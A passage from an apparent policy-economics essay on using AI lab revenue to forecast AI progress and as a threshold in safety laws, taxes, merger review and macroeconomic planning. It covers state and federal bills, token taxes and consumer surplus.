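If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, a gain of 29 points a year should have raised it about 86-fold. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. Either revenue now takes about 27 points to grow tenfold, or something hid the effect. METR's index includes internal models that Anthropic had not yet sold, and customers take time to adopt the models it does sell. METR's estimate of the speedup also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about the difficulty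 of the test questions. At 1.1, the old formula predicts growth of about 12.6-fold, close to the actual figure. The data therefore don't rule out the old formula, but the central estimate is far from fitting it.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a later milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. Several new calculations in the update produce dates by extrapolating the quality of AI's research judgment, employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates, but none extrapolates revenue. The update also uses the August model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, so the revenue fit may still have a small indirect influence.

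Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had just slowed sharply, so a forecaster who relied on revenue would have pushed the date back in the same weeks that METR's evidence brought it forward. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing for experiments probably drove much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the two trends could be connected, since a lab that uses more of its chips for experiments has fewer left to serve customers.

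Human-level AI in Larsen's sense had probably not arrived either. Larsen counts AI as human-level if losing it would slow a lab's AI research more than losing its people would. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, so losing the AIs would cut its pace by about 40%. Losing all the researchers would presumably cut it by much more.

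Tadepalli also argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about matching experts in every other field, where a shortage of data might hold AI back. If AI research speeds up greatly over the next year while AI revenue outside programming hardly grows, the case for such a bottleneck gets stronger.

Naam (2026) also criticizes the ECI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing the task lengths that people derive from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the derived lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If a benchmark point now corresponds to a smaller improvement on messy real work than it used to, it should also add less revenue, and a revenue forecast based on the old rate would be too early.

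### How the captured share moves the date

The captured share affects these forecasts through both the threshold and the growth rate.

Take the threshold first. If a forecaster sets it too high or too low by a factor k, the forecast date moves by

ln k / ln g

years. The table gives the size of the error.

| Error in the threshold | Tenfold growth a year | Sixfold | Threefold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
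| 2 times | 0.3 years | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 times | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

A suggestion in the discussion under *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) shows how a forecast based on revenue could be too late. A forecaster might expect full automation of coding around the time when AI coding revenue passes the combined income of all software engineers. But if competition leaves the labs with a tenth of the value of the work, AI could be doing all of it when revenue is only a tenth of that income. The forecast would then be 1.3 years late if revenue grows sixfold a year and 2.1 years late if it grows threefold, which is a tolerable error for a technology this uncertain.

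A captured share that keeps changing makes forecasts less accurate than a constant one does, because it distorts the growth rate of revenue. Suppose the total value of AI's work grows sixfold a year, and the milestone arrives when that value is 100 times today's, in about 2.6 years. A forecaster correctly calculates that revenue would also be 100 times higher if the captured share stayed the same, and extends the revenue trend to that point.

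| Captured share each year | Revenue growth | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by two thirds | 2-fold | 6.6 years | 4.1 years late |
| Halves | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.6 years late |
| Stays the same | 6-fold | 2.6 years | none |
| Rises by two thirds | 10-fold | 2.0 years | 0.6 years early |

If models turn into a commodity, the forecast is too late. In the second row, revenue would be only about 17 times today's level when the milestone arrived, and the forecaster would still be waiting for it to reach 100 times. If a lab gains pricing power, the forecast is too early. The error also grows with the distance to the milestone. If the milestone needed 1,000 times today's value, the forecast in the second row would be 2.4 years late instead of 1.6. A fixed error in the threshold, by contrast, shifts the forecast by the same amount however far off the milestone is.

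A falling share can do this for much longer than a rising one. Workers' reported time savings implied that labs captured about 17% of the value in mid-2026. From there the share can keep halving indefinitely, but it can rise at most sixfold, to 100%, which would take about three and a half years at the pace in the last row.

Anthropic's recent record has examples in both directions. Price cuts and discounts lowered its third-quarter revenue by about 3.5%. If that happened every quarter, sixfold growth would become 5.2-fold, and the forecast in the example would be less than three months late. The earlier widening of its margin matters much more. If the threefold rise in revenue per dollar of computing came entirely from pricing power and took one year, tenfold growth would have been about 3.3-fold without that rise. At that rate, revenue would take 3.8 years instead of two to grow a hundredfold.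 Some of the wider margin surely came from cheaper computing, so the true correction is smaller, but Larsen's trend and the ECI fit both include the years when the margin widened.

### Data that would separate progress from diffusion and pricing

The labs have most of the figures that would improve these forecasts. Suppose a lab's revenue grows sixfold in a year because it has three times as many customers, each uses four times as many tokens, and the price per token halves. To find out how much of the extra use comes from a better model, the lab could compare customers who moved to its new model with similar customers who stayed on the old one. If the first group quadrupled its use and the second doubled it, the better model accounts for a factor of two. Growth then divides into three parts:

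6 = 2 (better model) × 6 (diffusion) × ½ (lower price)

The diffusion part, which includes the new customers and the growing use of the old model, will run out once most firms have adopted AI. If it stopped while the other two continued, revenue would stop growing even though the models were still improving as fast as before. Someone who saw only the sixfold total would have no warning of this.

Customers who upgrade first probably have the most to gain, so this comparison would overstate the new model's contribution. A lab could avoid that by giving a new model to a random half of its business customers a few weeks before the rest and comparing what the two halves spend. This would separate the effect of capability from the effects of price and the spread of adoption, though a few weeks is too short to capture the full effect.

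Revenue broken down by the year customers signed up would show how much of the growth comes from new buyers, and revenue broken down by model would show how much customers spend on abilities that didn't exist a year ago. Forecasters would also need to know what share of a lab's computing serves customers. Anthropic's prospectus already estimates how much lower prices reduced its revenue between two quarters. If both labs published that estimate every quarter, forecasters could at least remove the effect of price changes from the growth rates they extrapolate.

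## Revenue and GDP as signals for policy

Several laws use revenue to decide which AI developers face the strictest safety rules, on the assumption that a developer with small sales poses a small risk. Governments also use profits, prices and GDP when they tax companies, review mergers and plan for changes in employment. Competition between labs can make these measures misleading in each case.

### Revenue thresholds in AI safety laws

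California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year (DLA Piper, 2025).

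Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 originally had no revenue threshold. In July 2025 a committee added one of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025). By September legislators had raised it to $500 million, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists as responses to the bill's opponents.

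New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same revenue test. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was based on the cost of the computing used in training, and it also covered models trained on a larger model's output, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Amendments signed on March 27, 2026 brought it into line with California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The penalty clause in the amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, names only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face the fine. Illinois, the third state with such a law, also uses the $500 million figure, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

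Revenue has practical advantages as a test. Bennett lists the July bill's aims for any future definition, including that developers could tell before training whether the rules would apply, and that the answer would be easy to work out and outsiders could check it. A company knows last year's sales before it starts training this year's model, but outsiders can check the figure easily only if the company publishes its accounts.

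### Developers that a revenue test misses

A test based on the previous year's revenue reacts slowly to a new company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. If California's law had been in force then, Anthropic would probably not have counted as large. Its run-rate revenue grew from about $0.1 billion to $1 billion during 2024, which implies revenue of about $390 million for the year if growth was smooth. The earlier $100 million test would have included the company.

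That gap has closed for the leading labs. Anthropic now takes in $500 million in under three days. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on a federal draft that also had a $500 million tier, notes that almost every developer is now either large or outside the rules. Counting affiliates' revenue also brings in big companies whose AI earns little. Meta, for example, makes no money directly from its open-weight models, but its advertising revenue puts it far above the threshold.

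An independent developer of open-weight models is the harder case. Suppose one trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $2 billion on AI development over three years. Other companies run the model for their own customers, who gain $5 billion a year from it. The table shows how four sets of rules would treat the developer if its own sales were $200 million a year and if they were $10 million. The row for the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses the July 2026 version.

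| Rules | Test for stricter duties | Sales of $200 million | Sales of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million of revenue last year | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Over 10^26 operations, over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Stricter duties | Basic duties |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Over 10^26 operations, over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Not covered | Not covered |
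| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | Stricter duties | Stricter duties |

The model is equally capable in both columns, and its users gain the same $5 billion. The developer's revenue gives almost no information about how much people use the model or what they could do with it. If releasing the weights makes misuse harder to prevent, the state laws place the lightest requirements on a developer whose safety plan might matter most.

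A lab that keeps its best model to itself causes a similar problem. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built superintelligent AI. A company like that could spend billions of dollars but, with no revenue, would never reach the higher tiers in California or under the July bill. California requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally, but a lab that only uses its models internally would not count as large because it has no sales.

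The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

### Computing and spending as alternatives

The EU applies stricter rules to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, regardless of who makes it or how much it earns. Training compute tracks capability more closely than revenue does, but not perfectly, because labs keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Outside estimates put the training of DeepSeek's V3, whose low price unsettled the industry in early 2025, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU and California thresholds.

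Lowering a computing threshold brings in more companies that nobody meant to regulate. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that set its threshold at 10^25 operations, arguing that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related case for regulating the large companies that build the strongest models, since criteria based on the models themselves can quickly go out of date.

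Development spending identifies those companies better than revenue does, because a lab has to pay for training even if it gives the model away. The U.S. House of Representatives' July *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such spending broadly, including training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether or not the company's accounts treat the money as an expense.

A developer enters a higher tier only if it exceeds both the spending and revenue thresholds, so a lab that spends heavily but has no sales stays out of that tier. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggests exempting start-ups based on either revenue or research spending. A law that exempted only companies that were small on both measures would still spare ordinary start-ups but would cover a well-funded lab with nothing to sell.

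Another weakness of the July bill is that it lets the government raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If competition drove prices down until a very capable developer earned less than $50 million over three years, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Congress has passed neither version.

A rule can also refer to capability itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act that would let a federal body require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. Regulators would then need a reliable measure of capability, which is harder to obtain than a sales figure.

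### Taxing AI profits and revenue

The Windfall Clause, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a way to share the gains if AI makes one company extraordinarily rich. AI developers would promise in advance to give away part of any profit above a very high level, measured as a share of world output. In the report's illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above 10%. Making the promise early costs a company little, since few expect ever to pay.

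World output is roughly $120 trillion, so payments would start at a profit of about $120 billion a year. That is as much as OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run-rate in September 2026, and both had operating losses that quarter. The next table shows a future scenario in which AI creates $10 trillion of value a year and one company earns all the profit.

| Share of the value kept as profit | Company's profit | Payment under the clause |
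|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 trillion | $771 billion |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $8.8 billion |
| 2.2% | $220 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $0 |

The third row uses Nordhaus's estimate of the share that American innovators kept. If two equal companies split that profit, neither would pay anything under the clause. The clause therefore insures against one company keeping most of the value, but it would raise almost nothing in a competitive market, however much AI transformed the economy. A tax on the labs' ordinary profits has the same limit, and it would miss gains that go to the chip makers and data center owners who supply them. A tax on all corporate profits would reach those gains.

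A tax on revenue raises money even when labs make losses. Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI companies might pay something like 3% of their revenue from model use to the government, an idea often called a token tax. On $121 billion of annual revenue, a 3% tax would raise about $3.6 billion a year.

Users bear most of a token tax in a commoditized market, but a lab with a large lead bears most of the tax itself. In the earlier example of two labs with identical models and costs of $1 a task, a 3% tax raises the price from $1 to about $1.03, and users pay all of it. If one lab's output is worth $5 more than its rival's, its price rises only from $6 to about $6.03. That lab owes about 18 cents in tax on each task and bears about 15 cents of it.

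A fixed charge of 10 cents per million tokens would add 2% to the price of a model that costs $5 per million and double the price of one that costs 10 cents. It would raise more money as use grew, even if prices fell. Between October and November 2026, paid token use rose 79% and spending rose 8%, so revenue from a fixed charge would have risen 79%, compared with only 8% for a percentage tax. Customers could avoid either tax by running open-weight models on their own hardware, since no lab bills them for that use.

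If most of the value already goes to users, some economists would say that competition has shared much of it without anyone having to collect money or decide who deserves it. Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate that consumers received 93% of the gains in 2024 supports that view, as does Nordhaus's work on earlier inventions.

But the gains from competition are spread unevenly. Nearly half of American adults don't use generative AI. In the curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted to their March 2026 survey, the 24% of users who would refuse $200 to give up AI for a month hold about 87% of the total surplus. High valuations are the least reliable part of that survey, so the true figure may be lower. The surplus from a free chatbot also doesn't replace the wages of a worker who loses a job to AI. Large consumer surplus weakens the case for a special tax on labs, but there is still a case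 for helping people who lose out, which governments could fund from other taxes.

### Mergers and coordinated prices

Competition gives users so much of the value that they could lose a great deal without it. The table shows how much they would lose in the earlier logit model, in which buyers differ in their tastes and two equal labs each charge $4.33 a task. If the labs merged, or secretly agreed to set prices together, they would maximize their joint profit. The table also includes the later case in which both labs' AI models become worth $90 more per task to every buyer. Revenue and surplus are per potential buyer.

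| | Price | Labs' combined revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, two rivals | $4.33 | $3.47 | $3.22 |
| Original models, merged | $6.18 | $3.79 | $1.90 |
| Better models, two rivals | $5.00 | $5.00 | $92 |
| Better models, merged | $89.57 | $87.55 | $7.58 |

With the original models, the merger costs users $1.32 each but adds only about 51 cents per user to the labs' profit. The rest is lost because some people stop buying. With the better models, the merger raises combined revenue more than 17-fold, although neither model has changed. Real mergers would have smaller effects as long as customers could switch to a third lab or a good open-weight model.

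The merger would do far more damage in the second case, even though the rivals' prices and revenue are almost as low as in the first. The labs' sales per buyer are $3.47 in the first case and $5 in the second, but users have $3.22 to lose in the first and $92 in the second. An enforcer who judged the stakes by sales would therefore miss most of the difference between the two cases.

To decide which products compete, antitrust enforcers often ask whether a single seller of all of them could profitably raise prices by about 5%. This test doesn't work for a free chatbot, because 5% of zero is zero. Enforcers can ask about a drop in quality instead, such as lower usage limits or more advertising, but quality has no agreed unit, so lawyers can argue over how large a drop counts.

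Some merger rules also overlook companies with small sales. In 2014 Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, which had hundreds of millions of users but had brought in about $10 million in revenue the year before. WhatsApp's sales were too small to trigger an automatic review by the European Commission. The Commission examined the deal only because three member states' own rules covered it and Facebook asked for a single review. Germany and Austria responded in 2017 by adding tests based on a deal's price. The same gap could appear if a leading AI lab bought a popular open-weight developer with little revenue, and the purchase price would be a better warning than that revenue.

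Choice experiments could help define these markets. In November 2025 an American judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta has a monopoly in personal social networking. The evidence included an experiment that paid people to use Facebook and Instagram less and recorded where they spent the time instead. Paying people to give up one chatbot would show whether they switched to another chatbot, a search engine or nothing, which would give enforcers a measure of competition that doesn't depend on price.

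### How governments read AI's effect on the economy

Central banks have noticed AI mainly through investment. As chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell said in September 2025 that the AI buildout was producing unusually large amounts of economic activity. Federal Reserve staff concluded in 2026 that its effect on overall productivity was still small. Both can be true, but they have different implications for interest rates. The economy can grow faster without inflation if AI lets it produce more with the same workers, but the same growth can push prices up if AI has so far mostly raised demand for chips, electricity and construction. A central bank that took fast GDP growth as proof of higher productivity could keep interest rates too low.

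Budget offices depend more on productivity, because tax revenue grows with output. In November 2025, during a global boom in AI investment, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1% a year. It did so because productivity growth had been disappointing for years, and it had little reason to let AI sales outweigh that record.

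Even a perfectly measured consumer surplus would be a poor guide to tax receipts, because people don't pay tax on the benefit they get from a free chatbot. US federal taxes are roughly 17% of GDP, so a forecaster who counted the $183 billion of AI surplus as income would expect about $31 billion of extra tax a year, none of which would be collected.

Labor agencies need to know which jobs AI is changing, and neither GDP nor a lab's revenue shows this. In February 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published case studies of occupations exposed to AI. It still projected that software developers' jobs would grow by 17.9% between 2023 and 2033, because it expected demand for software to keep rising. That projection came before coding agents were widely used, so it is weak evidence about the coming years. Heavy spending on agents doesn't prove it wrong, though, because firms can use them to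 write more software or to employ fewer programmers.

One remedy is to ask employers directly. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, includes disclosure rules for AI-related mass layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But employers may not know how much of a layoff is due to AI, and some would prefer to blame AI for cuts with other causes. Company earnings, by contrast, can understate AI's effect because competing firms pass their savings on to customers.

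### Acting late and acting on inflated estimates

A government that waits for AI to show up clearly in productivity statistics could wait for years after the models become capable, because firms take time to reorganize. Bennett quotes the International AI Safety Report's warnings that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared" and that early measures based on limited evidence might be ineffective or unnecessary.

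Inflated estimates of AI's benefits are a more specific danger under the July FRONTIER Act, which would require independent assessors to judge whether the largest developers had reduced risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. An assessor who credited a new model with the whole $183 billion of yearly consumer surplus would accept the model even if a catastrophe within the year were certain. But the $183 billion is the value to users of having all AI tools rather than none. If the new model is worth $5 billion a year more to users than the models they already have, the developer would have to bring the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 5%.

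Judging benefits by revenue would cause the opposite error. An open-weight model with no sales would seem to have no benefits, so any risk would appear to outweigh them.

The harm from a mistake differs between policies. A safety law that covers a small developer too early makes it write a plan that may be unnecessary, but waiting too long may mean the law comes after an irreversible accident. This is a reason to set low thresholds for publishing plans and reporting incidents, and to require stronger evidence before a government blocks a model. A new tax on labs can usually wait, since a government can raise it once profits appear. Merger decisions are more urgent, because separating two merged companies is much harder than stopping the merger.

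These laws also take time to take effect. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would be about five times as large by then, so a revenue threshold that suited the market when Congress voted could be badly out of date when the rules began.
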